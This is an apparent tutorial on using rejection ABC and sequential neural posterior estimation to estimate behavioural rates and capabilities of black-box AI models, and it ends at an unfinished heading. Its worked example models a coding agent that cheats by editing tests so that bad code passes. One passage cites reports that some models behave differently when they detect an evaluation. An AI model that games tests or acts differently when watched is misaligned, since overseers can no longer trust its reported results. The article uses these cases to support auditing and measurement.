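# Simulation-based inference for black-box AI systems: when sequential neural posterior estimation can replace rejection ABC

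## Estimating unknown quantities from a system that can only be run forwards

Simulation-based inference is a family of statistical methods for estimating unknown quantities using a simulator, a computer program that imitates how the data came about. The simulator takes a value of the unknown quantity and returns random data. For instance, an epidemic simulator takes the infectiousness of a disease and returns a series of daily case counts. But a health agency starts with the case counts and wants to estimate the infectiousness. Simulation-based methods run the simulator many times with different values and use the results to work out which values could plausibly have produced the real data.

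Simulation-based inference methods exist because running a model forwards is often much easier than reasoning backwards from its output. Beaumont (2010), in *Approximate Bayesian Computation in Evolution and Ecology*, describes this asymmetry as central to scientific enquiry. Rejection ABC (approximate Bayesian computation), the oldest of these methods, keeps the parameter values whose simulated data fall close to the real data. Sequential neural posterior estimation (SNPE) trains a neural network on simulated data in several rounds and often needs far fewer simulator runs. Both methods are relevant to people who study AI models, because they can often run a model without being able to look inside it.

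### Bayes' rule

Both methods are Bayesian. They describe what is known about an unknown quantity, the parameter θ, with a probability distribution, and they update that distribution when data come in. The prior, p(θ), is the distribution over θ before the data. The real data are called the observation, x. The likelihood, p(x | θ), is the probability of the data as a function of θ, and the posterior, p(θ | x), is the distribution over θ after the update.

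A coding agent is a language model that works through programming tasks by itself, reading files, changing them and running tests. Let θ be the probability that the agent completes a task of a given kind, and suppose for simplicity that θ can only be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. We have no reason beforehand to favour any of these values, so the prior gives each a probability of 1/3. The agent then attempts ten tasks and completes seven. The likelihood of that result is 120 × θ⁷ × (1 − θ)³, where 120 is the number of ways to place seven successes among ten attempts.

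| θ | Prior | Likelihood of 7 in 10 | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.0008 | 0.0003 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.1172 | 0.0391 | 0.367 |
| 0.8 | 0.333 | 0.2013 | 0.0671 | 0.631 |

The last column is the fourth column divided by its total, 0.1064, so that the probabilities add up to one. The ten attempts almost rule out 0.2 but do little to distinguish between the other two values.

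Bayes' rule is this calculation in general form:

p(θ | x) = p(x | θ) p(θ) / p(x)

The denominator p(x), known as the evidence, is the sum of likelihood times prior over every possible θ, or an integral if θ is continuous. The integral also becomes hard to compute when there are many parameters, but statisticians have long avoided computing it by using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a kind of random walk that visits each value of θ in proportion to its posterior probability. But this method requires the likelihood at every value it visits, and a simulator usually doesn't provide it.

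### Easy to simulate, hard to calculate

In the ten-task example, the likelihood took one line of algebra to derive. Deriving it is much harder when θ affects an intermediate step of the run and the log records only the final result.

Suppose the agent takes 30 steps on each task, and at each step it reads a file, edits the program, edits the tests or runs the tests. The agent can cheat by editing the tests, because a weakened test will pass a bad program. Let θ now be the probability that, after a test fails, the agent edits the tests instead of the program. Nobody saved the individual steps, and the log records only whether the agent passed each task and how many tokens it used (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write).

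A simulator for this agent is easy to write. The program draws a first step at random, then a second with probabilities that depend on θ and on the first, and so on to the thirtieth. It then adds up the tokens and returns a pass or a fail. *The frontier of simulation-based inference* (Cranmer, Brehmer and Louppe, 2019) similarly defines a simulator as a program that takes parameters, samples a series of hidden states and then produces data. Each run follows one path and needs no information about the others.

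An analyst who wants the likelihood has to know about all of them. A run of two steps shows the arithmetic. Say that at each step the agent edits the tests with probability θ and the program with probability 1 − θ, and that it passes with probability 0.9 if it has touched the tests at all and 0.5 if it has not. There are four possible sequences. The likelihood of a pass is the probability of each sequence times the chance of passing after it, added up:

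p(pass | θ) = 0.5 (1 − θ)² + 0.9 × 2θ(1 − θ) + 0.9 θ²

This comes to 0.576 at θ = 0.1 and to 0.8 at θ = 0.5, so a pass is mild evidence of cheating. For the full agent, write z for a whole sequence of steps z₁, z₂, …, z₃₀. The formula that Cranmer and colleagues give for simulators of this step-by-step kind then becomes:

p(x | θ) = Σ p(x | θ, z) × p₁(z₁ | θ) × p₂(z₂ | θ, z₁) × … × p₃₀(z₃₀ | θ, z₁, …, z₂₉)

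where the sum runs over every possible z. Any single term is easy to compute. But four choices at each of 30 steps make 4³⁰ sequences, about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. A computer that got through a billion of them per second would need more than 36 years, and would then have the likelihood at one value of θ. A real agent is worse, since each of its steps is a passage of text and not a pick from four options.

Statisticians call such a likelihood intractable. It does exist, because the simulator fully determines it, so Cranmer and colleagues consider the field's older name, "likelihood-free inference", a bit of a misnomer. *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models* (2025) also makes the point that the likelihood exists but either has no available formula or has one that takes too much computation to evaluate.

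However, a likelihood can be tractable even when a system has hidden steps, which matters for AI models. *Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Sunnåker, Busetto et al., 2013) illustrates rejection ABC on a system that flips between two hidden states, A and B, with an unknown probability θ at each time step, while an instrument sometimes misreads the state. The 20 readings in the example allow 2²⁰ hidden paths, just over a million, but the exact posterior is still quick to compute, and the paper includes a plot of it next to the ABC result. Because the next state depends only on the current one, an algorithm can add up the probabilities of all the paths that are in state A at a given step, do the same for B, and carry forward just those two totals instead of tracking every path separately.

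Sequences can't be merged this way for a language model, because each step depends on the whole transcript so far. Merging might well be possible in an analyst's simplified simulator of the agent. If the chance of each action depends only on the previous action, a program can keep one running total for each combination of last action and tokens used so far, which reduces the sum over 10¹⁸ sequences to a calculation a laptop can do. Analysts should check for this before using a simulation-based method.

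It is also worth checking the log, because part of the difficulty comes from what the company chose not to record. *Latent Target Score Matching, with an application to Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) gives the example of a ball that bounces left or right as it falls through rows of nails, where the observer sees only the bin in which it lands. Computing the probability of a bin requires a sum over paths, but the joint probability of a bin and one known path is often easy to write down. Similarly, if the company had stored the agent's 30 steps, an analyst could count how often the agent edited the tests after a failure and how often it edited the program, then estimate θ with the kind of algebra used for the ten tasks.

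In a milder version of the problem, a likelihood is available but slow to compute. Thiele (2026), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology*, treats this as a separate reason to use simulation-based inference, because astronomers may need posteriors for a great many objects and particle physicists may need them in real time. A trained network is then useful even where a conventional calculation would work.

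When the likelihood cannot be computed, the analyst can still run the simulator to generate pairs of parameter values and data, as many as the budget allows. For a fixed θ, the fraction of runs that return exactly the observed result, say a pass with 41,200 tokens, estimates the likelihood. But exact matches on a token count are rare, and the analyst would have to repeat the runs for each new θ. Rejection ABC accepts near matches instead, while neural methods train a network to predict θ from the simulated data.

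If the log covers 200 separate tasks and the runs do not influence one another, the likelihood of the whole log is the product of 200 single-run likelihoods. The 30 steps within a run do influence one another, so a run's likelihood cannot be split into a similar product over its logged results, and each run counts as a single observation however long it is. This difference will affect how much computation is needed.

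### From a thought experiment to neural networks

*Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician* (Rubin, 1984) described the basic procedure as a thought experiment. Draw θ from the prior, simulate data, and keep θ only if the simulated data equal the real data. The values kept are draws from the posterior. According to *Approximate Bayesian Computational methods* (Marin, Pudlo and colleagues, 2011), Rubin meant this as an intuitive account of what a posterior is, not as a method for problems without a likelihood. Population geneticists applied the idea in the late 1990s. They had DNA from living people but no record of the family tree behind it, so their likelihoods were sums over all possible trees. *Inferring coalescence times from DNA sequence data* (Tavaré, Balding and colleagues, 1997) estimated how long ago a sample's most recent common ancestor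 lived. It reduced the sequences to a single number for which, as Beaumont explains, a formula was still available. *Population Growth of Human Y Chromosomes* (Pritchard, Seielstad and colleagues, 1999) used no such formula. It summarised the Y chromosomes of 445 men in three numbers and kept the parameter values whose simulated numbers came within about 10% of the real ones. Each analysis took at least a million simulator runs, of which roughly one in a thousand were kept. The name "approximate Bayesian computation" followed in 2002.

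The neural approach goes back to *Fast ε-free Inference of Simulation Models with Bayesian Conditional Density Estimation* (Papamakarios and Murray, 2016). Papamakarios and Murray trained a network to output the posterior directly and used its early estimates to choose which parameter values to simulate next. The main argument for SNPE is that it can need fewer simulations than ABC. In some cases, they report, the network learned an accurate approximation of the whole posterior from fewer runs than the ABC methods needed for a single accepted value.

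### What there is to estimate about an AI model

Five terms recur whenever the system under study is an AI model.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deployed model | The model whose θ is unknown, in the form in which its users meet it | A coding agent that a company sells by subscription |
| Black-box access | The ability to send inputs and read outputs, without sight of the model's weights or internal computations | An outside auditor has an ordinary account and pays per call |
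| Behavioural rate | The probability that a model shows a given behaviour on an input drawn from a stated distribution | A chatbot states a wrong dose in 2 of every 1,000 medication questions from patients |
| Capability threshold | The task difficulty at which a model's success rate falls to a stated level | An agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled programmer four hours |
| Judge | The person or model that labels whether an output shows the behaviour | A second language model reads each answer and marks it as a refusal or not |

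The definition of a behavioural rate includes the words "stated distribution" because the rate depends on which prompts the system receives. A chatbot can have one rate of wrong doses for patients' questions, another for nurses' questions and another for an examiner's trick questions. These rates can differ by more than a difference in topic would explain. Some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the report that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. A rate estimated on test prompts may therefore not hold in real use.

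The term "black box" also needs care, because the statistical literature applies it to simulators. *Simulation-Based Inference* (Deistler, Boelts and colleagues, 2025) recommends its methods for black-box simulators, meaning programs that an analyst can run without access to their inner workings. Such a program still takes θ as an input. A deployed model does not, so an auditor with black-box access cannot set its rate of wrong doses to 1% to see what answers it would give. The deployed model supplies the observation, and the auditor needs a separate simulator.

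The simulation budget is the number of times an analyst can run the simulator, and the query budget is the number of times they can call the deployed model. In the sciences that developed these methods, the simulation budget is usually the tighter one. Thiele names training with limited simulation budgets as the critical problem for cosmology and astrophysics, where each run may take a lot of computation to simulate cosmic structure and the observation is already in hand. With an AI model, the query budget can easily be the tighter one. A program that imitates a judge who mislabels 5% of answers is a few lines long and can run a million times quickly, whereas each call to the deployed model costs money and, for an agent on a long task, perhaps takes hours. Cutting the million runs to a thousand would save that auditor almost nothing. In other problems, every simulator run is itself a call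 to a language model, and the same cut would determine whether the study is affordable. We therefore need to ask whether a method that saves simulator runs also saves what is scarce when the system under study is an AI model.

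## What serves as the simulator when the system under study is an AI model

Rejection ABC and SNPE require a simulator that can be run at a chosen θ. An auditor cannot run a deployed model this way, because no deployed model has a control for its rate of misbehaviour. Even the company that built a chatbot cannot simply set it to give wrong doses 3% of the time. The rate depends on the chatbot's training, its instructions and the questions people ask it, so the company has to measure it after every change.

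There are three ways to arrange a separate simulator.

| Arrangement | θ | Data | Cost of one run | Who could do it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. A statistical model of the test | A behavioural rate or a capability threshold | The judge's labels, or passes and fails | Almost nothing | Anyone who can query the deployed model |
| B. A controllable copy or stand-in | A setting, such as how randomly the model picks its words | Responses, or numbers computed from them | One model call per response | The developer, or an outsider with a close enough model |
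| C. A larger simulation with the AI model inside it | Traits of the users, tools or other agents around the model | Logs of real interactions | Every call in every simulated interaction | Whoever holds the logs, usually the company |

### Arrangement A: a statistical model of the test

In arrangement A, the deployed model supplies only the observation. The simulator is a short program that imitates the test. Say the auditor sends 200 medication questions to the chatbot, and a second language model judges the answers. Pharmacists have checked a sample of the judge's labels, so the auditor knows the judge catches 80% of wrong doses and wrongly flags 1% of correct ones. The simulator takes a value of θ, the rate of wrong doses, and makes each of 200 imaginary answers wrong with probability θ. It then flags each wrong answer with probability 0.8 and each correct one with probability 0.01. At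 θ = 3%, the chance of a flag is 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.01 × 0.97 = 0.0337, so a typical run returns six or seven flags, about two of them false alarms.

A laptop can run 100,000 of these simulations in seconds, without running a language model. The likelihood for a test this simple can also be written in one line, as it often can for tests of behavioural rates.

For a capability threshold, the simulator needs a curve in place of a constant rate. *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (2024) fits one that psychologists use to relate the strength of a stimulus to a person's chance of responding correctly:

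P(correct at level x) = γ + (1 − λ − γ) × S(x; m, w)

S is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, with threshold m and width w. The guess rate γ is the chance of being right by luck, and the lapse rate λ is the chance of getting an easy item wrong. The same formula can describe an AI model if x measures how easy a task is. For example, on four-option questions with γ = 0.25 and λ = 0.05, the model scores 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 60% at the midpoint of the curve. An analyst who ignored guessing and took a 50% score as the midpoint would choose tasks that are too hard. The researchers trained their network on 50,000 simulated pairs, which take little compute to generate because each needs only a few random draws from a formula.

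The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, developed *HiBayES*, a framework for hierarchical Bayesian models of evaluations, including tests of agents. A hierarchical model gives each task its own success rate and treats those rates as draws from a shared distribution. Ten attempts at one task therefore count for less than one attempt at each of ten tasks, which is right if the aim is to predict performance on new tasks.

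### What the model of the test has to include

The program in the dosing example includes the judge's mistakes because they affect the labels. Many more such factors influence the results of ability tests. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, the abstract of a talk at ICML 2026, treats an ability as a latent quantity that testers must infer from performance. The inference depends on a prior over hypotheses about how the system solves the task, a likelihood that reflects the task's demands, and an average over auxiliary factors, such as prompt formatting, that can affect performance independently of the ability.

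Raphaël Millière, a philosopher at Oxford, and Jennifer Hu present a similar idea in a talk announced in Hughes (2026), *MQ Philosophy WIP*. On their view, a test result is evidence that a system has an ability to the extent that the result is more probable for a system with the ability than for one without it. The ratio of the two probabilities is called the Bayes factor.

Suppose a model with some reasoning ability normally passes 90% of test items, and a model without it passes 20% by luck. The test requires answers in an odd format, which has a 50% chance of interfering with the model under study. If it does, the model would pass only 30% of items even with the ability. The probability of failing one item is therefore 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.4 with the ability and 0.8 without it, so one failure counts 2 to 1 against the ability. It would count 8 to 1 if the tester knew the format was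 harmless.

The format either hinders the model throughout the test or not at all, so the items are not independent. Ten failures in a row have a probability of 0.5 × 0.7¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.1¹⁰ = 0.014 with the ability and 0.8¹⁰ = 0.107 without it, a ratio of 7.6 to 1 against the ability. A tester who treated the items as independent would raise the single-item ratio of 2 to the tenth power and get 1,024 to 1. A simulator contains the same mistake if it draws the format's effect separately for each item instead of once per simulated test. Rejection ABC and SNPE would both carry that mistake into the posterior, however many simulations they used.

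*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) found that the demands of a task can hide what less capable models can do, so conclusions about their abilities depend on the choice of metric. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, use the term "auxiliary oversight" for testers' failure to consider factors that impair a competent model's performance.

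The ICML abstract goes further and argues that behaviour is weaker evidence about language models than about people. Decades of research give psychologists strong priors about how people solve tasks, and they understand factors such as attention and working memory well enough to average over them. For language models, the priors are weak and comparable factors are poorly understood, so several accounts of how a model does a task may fit its behaviour equally well. The abstract recommends distinguishing between them by studying the model's internal computations (mechanistic interpretability), which an auditor with black-box access can't do.

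However, this argument is about which computations a model uses. How often the chatbot answers patients' questions with a wrong dose is a fact about its behaviour, and an auditor can estimate it without knowing how the chatbot arrives at a dose. The problem returns if the auditor wants to say what the chatbot is capable of, or how it would perform on a differently worded test.

### Arrangement B: a controllable copy or stand-in

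In arrangement B, the simulator is itself an AI system whose settings the analyst can change. These include the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next word, and the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. An analyst who suspects that a provider has changed a setting can run a copy of the model at many values of that setting and see which ones produce responses like the deployed model's. The developer has an exact copy, but an outsider must use a model with public weights, or a paid service that exposes the setting, and assume that it behaves like the deployed model.

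*Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much responses can reveal about three hidden settings: the software that serves the model, the code that carries out attention (one of the model's main computations) and the type of graphics chip. At temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable word, the method identified all three correctly every time. At a temperature of 0.9, average accuracy fell to 76% for the serving software, 46% for the attention code and 58% for the chip. Each of these predictions combined 50 samples, but accuracy stopped improving after about 10 to 20.

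That procedure is close to NPE with a short list of possible values for θ, because it learns from outputs with known settings and then predicts the settings behind new ones. But accuracy only measures how often the best guess is right, and a posterior should also give reliable probabilities for the other candidates.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares responses with those from a default configuration, which has a temperature of 0.5, and tests whether the settings differ. On two small open models, the test detected changes more reliably than two standard statistical tests. This is enough for an auditor who only wants to know whether a provider has departed from its advertised settings. To estimate the actual temperature, with a measure of uncertainty, the auditor would need responses from the stand-in at many temperatures.

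A stand-in can also provide the missing control for misbehaviour. A developer could send each question either to an ordinary model, with probability 97%, or to a model trained to misstate doses, with probability 3%. This gives a system with a known misbehaviour rate of about 3%, but each response requires a model call, whereas the few lines of code in arrangement A simulate the labels without any. The extra calls are worthwhile mainly if the developer doesn't know how accurately the judge labels real text.

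### Arrangement C: a larger simulation

In arrangement C, the AI model is one part of a simulation, and θ describes the parts around it. For example, an airline might have logs of real conversations with its AI support agent and want to know what share of customers give up after one unhelpful answer, and what share misremember their booking number. In the simulator, a language model plays customers with those traits and the agent replies as usual. The unknown quantities describe the customers, so nobody has to set the agent's misbehaviour rate.

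Analysts already use neural posterior estimation to fit agent-based models, which simulate many simple agents interacting. *Simulation-Efficient Double-Flow Neural Posterior Estimation for Agent-Based Models* (2026) describes the number of simulator runs and the computation they require as a practical constraint even for these models. It addresses this by training one network to generate data summaries from parameters and another to estimate the posterior from a summary. The constraint is much tighter when the agents are language models. Simulating one copy of a log of 500 conversations, each with ten turns per side, takes 10,000 model calls.

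It is also hard to make a language model behave like a customer. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, used 483 episodes in which people brought airline and retail tasks to an agent, which succeeded in 61% of them. With simulated users, the agent's success rate was off by 5 to 54 percentage points, depending on the method and the language model playing the user. Their method, CUE, encodes a recorded session as a list of numbers and turns that into written instructions for the language model. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the user, the error was 12 points with CUE and 21 without a persona. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it was 32 to 35 points with CUE and 21 without a persona. CUE's numbers are fitted descriptions of users, and the method gives no posterior over them.

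The error can also change direction. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that tests with simulated users underestimated agents' success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderate ones. Adjusting a single parameter for the helpfulness of all simulated users would therefore reduce one error but increase the other. To match the logs, θ would have to include something that varies with task difficulty.

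Some researchers correct the simulator's output instead. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026) simulates experiments in which a company shows two versions of a product to two groups of users. The raw simulator overestimated users' activity, so the researchers ran it on the period before each experiment, when both groups saw the same version and the real outcomes were known, and fitted a correction curve. They say this takes far fewer resources than training a model on behavioural data but is less powerful. The correction improves predictions, but an airline would still not learn what share of its customers give up early.

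*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) proposes reducing the expense by replacing each language-model agent with a simple surrogate, whose few parameters are estimated from a small number of queries. A laptop can then simulate a population of any size. The researchers report reproducing eight published simulations, including an economy, an epidemic and a congestion game. With surrogates, arrangement C resembles arrangement A in needing some queries at the start and very little computation for each run afterwards. But the surrogates are meant for questions about the whole population, such as whether it shifts abruptly from one state to another, and would be of little use for studying how an agent handles one angry customer.

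*G-Sim* (2025) uses a language model to design the simulator rather than as the system under study. It can then fit the simulator's parameters, θ, by NPE with a budget of 1,000 runs. These parameters describe whatever the simulator imitates.

### Two budgets

In arrangement A, a study may use 200 queries to the deployed model and 100,000 simulations. The simulations cost almost nothing, so using SNPE to run fewer of them would save little money. Running more simulations would not make the estimate much more precise either, because the number of queries limits its precision. At a true rate of 3%, the share of wrong doses in 200 answers has a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points, even with a perfect judge, and halving that would take 800 queries.

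In arrangement B, each simulated dataset must be the same size as the real one. If the observation is 200 responses, one simulation takes 200 calls to the stand-in, and 1,000 simulations take 200,000. The number of calls to the stand-in therefore grows with the number of simulations, while the deployed model still receives only 200 queries. If rejection ABC needed 100,000 simulations and SNPE needed 1,000, switching to SNPE would save 19.8 million calls.

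The factor of 200 arises partly because NPE, as Deistler and colleagues explain, has to train on as many simulated trials per value of θ as the real data contain. A related method, neural likelihood estimation, trains a network to output the likelihood of a single trial, and these likelihoods can then be multiplied if the trials are independent. Deistler and colleagues trained one such network on 200,000 single trials of a five-parameter model of human decision-making, then used it for subjects with 100 and 200 trials. An analyst who can make 200,000 calls can cover 1,000 values of θ with NPE or 200,000 with neural likelihood estimation. The choice of method matters a great deal when each trial is a call to a language model, but little in arrangement A.

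### Two meanings of "sequential"

In SNPE, "sequential" means that the analyst uses the results of earlier simulations to choose which θ to simulate next. Cranmer and colleagues call the general idea active learning, in which the analyst runs the simulator at the values expected to be most informative. The observation stays fixed throughout, so SNPE can go through ten rounds of simulation without sending the deployed model another prompt.

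In testing, "sequential" can also mean choosing which prompt to send next. *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a Bayesian model of the answers so far to pick the next prompt. The framework in the talk Hughes announced would choose the experiment expected to remove the most uncertainty about the subject.

The model that failed ten items in an odd format shows how much the choice can matter. If it has the ability, the format almost certainly caused the failures, and it would pass an eleventh item in that format with probability 0.3. If it lacks the ability, the probability is 0.2. A pass would therefore count only 1.5 to 1 in favour of the ability, and a failure would barely count against it. A question in a plain format known to cause no trouble also takes one query, but the probabilities are 0.9 with the ability and 0.2 without it, so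 a pass counts 4.5 to 1 in favour and a failure 8 to 1 against.

In arrangement A, only choosing better prompts reduces the number of queries. In arrangement B, better prompts can also reduce calls to the stand-in, because every simulated dataset repeats the test. If 50 well-chosen prompts are as informative as 200 ordinary ones, 1,000 simulations take 50,000 calls instead of 200,000.

Choosing prompts this way makes a behavioural rate harder to estimate, because the rate is defined for a stated distribution of inputs. An auditor who asks mostly about children's doses, because the chatbot struggles with them, will see a higher share of wrong answers than patients do. The statistical model of the test then has to include how the error rate varies between kinds of question and how often patients ask each kind.

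## Rejection ABC: how tolerance and summary statistics set accuracy and cost

Rejection ABC needs a simulator, a prior and a rule for measuring how far apart two datasets are. The analyst first reduces the observation to one or more summary statistics, s_obs, and picks a tolerance ε. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a value of θ from the prior.
2. Run the simulator once at that value.
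3. Compute the same summary statistics, s, from the simulated data.
4. Keep θ if the distance between s and s_obs is at most ε, and otherwise discard it.

With ε at zero, this is Rubin's thought experiment applied to the summaries. A value of θ survives step 4 with a probability equal to its likelihood, so the accepted values follow the posterior although nobody has calculated a likelihood. For a tolerance above zero, the accepted values follow a slightly different distribution:

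p_ABC(θ | s_obs) ∝ p(θ) × P(distance between s and s_obs ≤ ε | θ)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". ABC can therefore be read as an ordinary Bayesian analysis with a blurred likelihood, as Sisson, Fan and Beaumont (2018) explain in *Overview of Approximate Bayesian Computation*. As ε shrinks to zero, the result approaches the exact posterior given the summaries. If ε is so large that every draw passes, the result is just the prior.

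The distribution of accepted values can differ from the true posterior because the tolerance is above zero or because the summaries omit information about θ that the full data contain. More computation reduces only the error from the tolerance.

### Six flags in 200 responses

A judge flags 6 of 200 responses from a deployed model. We assume that the judge makes no mistakes, so θ is the rate of the flagged behaviour, and that the prior is uniform between 0 and 1. This problem doesn't need ABC, because we know the likelihood is proportional to θ⁶ × (1 − θ)¹⁹⁴. The exact posterior is a beta distribution, Beta(7, 195), with a mean of 7/202, or 3.5%, and a standard deviation of 1.28 percentage points. We can compare ABC's approximations with this posterior to see how accurate they are.

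With a uniform prior, every count from 0 to 200 flags is equally probable before the test. If rejection ABC requires an exact match, it therefore accepts one draw in 201 on average.

| Tolerance ε | Counts accepted | Acceptance rate | Mean of accepted θ | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6 | 1 in 201 (0.5%) | 3.5% | 1.28 points |
| 1 | 5 to 7 | 3 in 201 (1.5%) | 3.5% | 1.35 points |
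| 3 | 3 to 9 | 7 in 201 (3.5%) | 3.5% | 1.62 points |
| 6 | 0 to 12 | 13 in 201 (6.5%) | 3.5% | 2.25 points |
| 20 | 0 to 26 | 27 in 201 (13.4%) | 6.9% | 4.24 points |

At ε = 3, the accepted values are an equal mixture of seven exact posteriors, one for each count from 3 to 9. Their means range from 2.0% to 5.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.99 points. Combined with the average width of the seven posteriors, this spread gives the accepted values a standard deviation of 1.62 points. At ε = 20, the mean is also too high, because counts can't fall below zero and so the accepted range extends much further above 6 than below it.

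Sisson and colleagues found the same pattern when estimating how densely microscopic particles occur in a block of steel from the 112 particles visible in one slice. When they accepted only simulations with exactly 112 particles, they kept about 25,000 of 5 million draws (0.5%), and the result matched a posterior computed from the likelihood. Tolerances of 10 and 20 particles raised acceptance to 10.5% and 20.5% but visibly widened the posterior. They show that ABC with a count as its summary always gives an average of the posteriors for neighbouring counts, weighted by how probable each count is under the prior.

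For the 200 responses, 100,000 simulations would give about 500 exact matches, enough to estimate the posterior mean to within about 0.06 points. That error is small compared with the 1.28 points of uncertainty that come from having only 200 responses. There is little reason to use a tolerance in arrangement A, where simulations cost almost nothing, but each simulation in arrangement B takes 200 model calls, so the choice of ε depends on what those calls cost.

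### Choosing the summaries

In this model of the test, the number of flags is a sufficient summary, meaning that it contains all the information in the 200 labels about θ. Comparing the labels one by one would give the same posterior, but an analyst could accept a draw only if the simulator flagged the same six responses. There are about 82 billion ways to place six flags among 200 responses, so an exact match would occur about once in 17 trillion draws.

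Rejection ABC can discard most draws even when the dataset is tiny. Sisson and colleagues consider two batches of five trials, with one success in the first and two in the second. Matching the batches in order accepts 5 draws in 132, matching them in either order accepts 5 in 66, and matching only the total number of successes accepts 1 in 11. All three give the exact posterior.

Suppose the auditor has only the number of flags among the first 100 responses, which was three. Requiring an exact match gives a standard deviation of 1.91 points. This is larger than the 1.62 points from a tolerance of 3 on the full count, and running more simulations will not reduce it.

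A single formula from Sisson and colleagues contains both errors. Take n measurements from a normal distribution with known standard deviation σ and an unknown mean, and let the summary be the average of only a fraction ω of them. If the chance of acceptance falls off with distance as a bell curve of standard deviation ε, instead of dropping sharply to zero, the variance of the likelihood becomes:

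σ²/(ωn) + ε²

If the summary included every measurement and the match were exact, the posterior variance would be σ²/n. The analyst knows ε, so with plenty of data they can subtract ε² from the posterior variance. Correcting for ω is harder because nobody knows how much information is missing from most real summaries.

For many simulators, no short list of statistics is sufficient, so the analyst has to settle for an informative one. Sisson and colleagues tested this approach on 1,000 draws from the g-and-k distribution, a four-parameter family that is easy to simulate but has no formula for its density. They ran 100,000 simulations and kept the parameter values from the closest 0.5%. When they compared all 1,000 numbers directly, the true parameter values were not near the accepted ones. When they instead compared four numbers based on the data's octiles (the cut points that divide the data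 into eight equal parts), the true values lay in the middle of the accepted ones. The summaries lose some information, but in this case the much closer match they allowed more than made up for the loss.

A set of summary statistics that works well for one dataset may do worse on another. In a population genetics example, Sisson and colleagues used four summaries of DNA sequences to estimate a mutation rate and a growth rate. On 22 sequences from Biaka people in central Africa, ABC closely matched the results of a much slower full-likelihood calculation. On a simulated dataset with a weaker signal of growth, the same four summaries shifted the posterior towards higher values of both parameters.

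Adding summaries can also make estimates worse. Sisson and colleagues estimated the rate of a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, from the five counts 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5. The average is sufficient, so adding the standard deviation makes no difference when matching is exact. But at a tolerance of 0.3, adding it raised the estimate, because these counts vary as much as counts with a higher average normally would.

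The distance should also account for the scales of the summaries and the correlation between them. If an auditor summarises a test by the number of flags and the total number of tokens, the difference in tokens will make up almost all of an unscaled distance. In a test with two correlated summaries on different scales, Sisson and colleagues needed about 183 simulations per accepted draw with ordinary distance, 161 after correcting for scale, and 84 after correcting for correlation as well.

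### Why several summaries cost so much

With q continuous summaries, the accepted region is a q-dimensional ball around s_obs, and its volume is proportional to ε^q. When ε is small, the acceptance rate is also roughly proportional to ε^q. Halving the tolerance then roughly halves the acceptance rate with one summary, but divides it by about 1,024 with ten.

Suppose an auditor tests for ten separate behaviours, each with its own unknown rate and uniform prior, and collects 200 responses per test. Each test gives 6 flags. About one draw in 10²³ would match all ten counts exactly. If each count could be off by up to 3, about one draw in 4 × 10¹⁴ would be accepted. To accept one draw in a thousand, the auditor would need a tolerance of 94 on each count, so a simulated test with 100 flags would count as a match for one with 6.

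Here each count depends on only one rate and the priors are independent, so the auditor can avoid the problem by running ABC separately for each of the ten counts. With 100,000 simulations per behaviour, each run gives about 500 exact matches. This doesn't work when the parameters can't be separated this way. In a hierarchical model, for instance, each count carries information about all ten rates. For an agent with hidden steps, the pass rate and the token total may both depend on every parameter.

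### How error falls as simulations increase

An analyst with more computing time can lower ε, collect more accepted draws, or do some of each. Barber, Voss and Webster (2013), in *The Rate of Convergence for Approximate Bayesian Computation*, worked out the best division for an estimate such as the posterior mean, assuming q continuous, sufficient summaries. Their argument combines three facts about small tolerances:

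- The tolerance shifts the estimate by an amount proportional to ε².
- Chance variation among n accepted draws adds an error proportional to 1/√n.
- The number of simulations per accepted draw is proportional to 1/ε^q.

It is wasteful to make one of the two errors much smaller than the other, so ε² should shrink in step with 1/√n. This means that n grows as 1/ε⁴. The total number of simulations is then proportional to 1/ε^(q+4), and the error is proportional to ε², so:

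error ∝ (number of simulations)^(−2/(q+4))

If the analyst could draw directly from the posterior, the exponent would be −1/2 for any number of summaries. The next table shows the practical effect of this difference.

| | Increase in simulations to halve the error | Increase to cut the error tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct draws from the posterior | 4 times | 100 times |
| ABC, 1 summary | 5.7 times | 316 times |
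| ABC, 2 summaries | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| ABC, 4 summaries | 16 times | 10,000 times |
| ABC, 10 summaries | 128 times | 10 million times |

Barber and colleagues checked the formula on a toy problem with two summary statistics. The formula predicts that the squared error falls as the number of simulations raised to the power −0.667, and they measured an exponent of −0.671.

The formula describes how quickly a given analysis improves, but the starting error differs between problems. Barber and colleagues therefore advise caution in using it to compare problems with different numbers of summaries, and they cite a suggestion that ABC can succeed in practice with more summaries than the theory implies. The formula also doesn't apply to a count that the simulator can match exactly. In the 6-in-200 example, ε can be zero, so there is no shift to remove and the error falls at the faster rate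 in the table's first row.

### Setting the tolerance as a quantile

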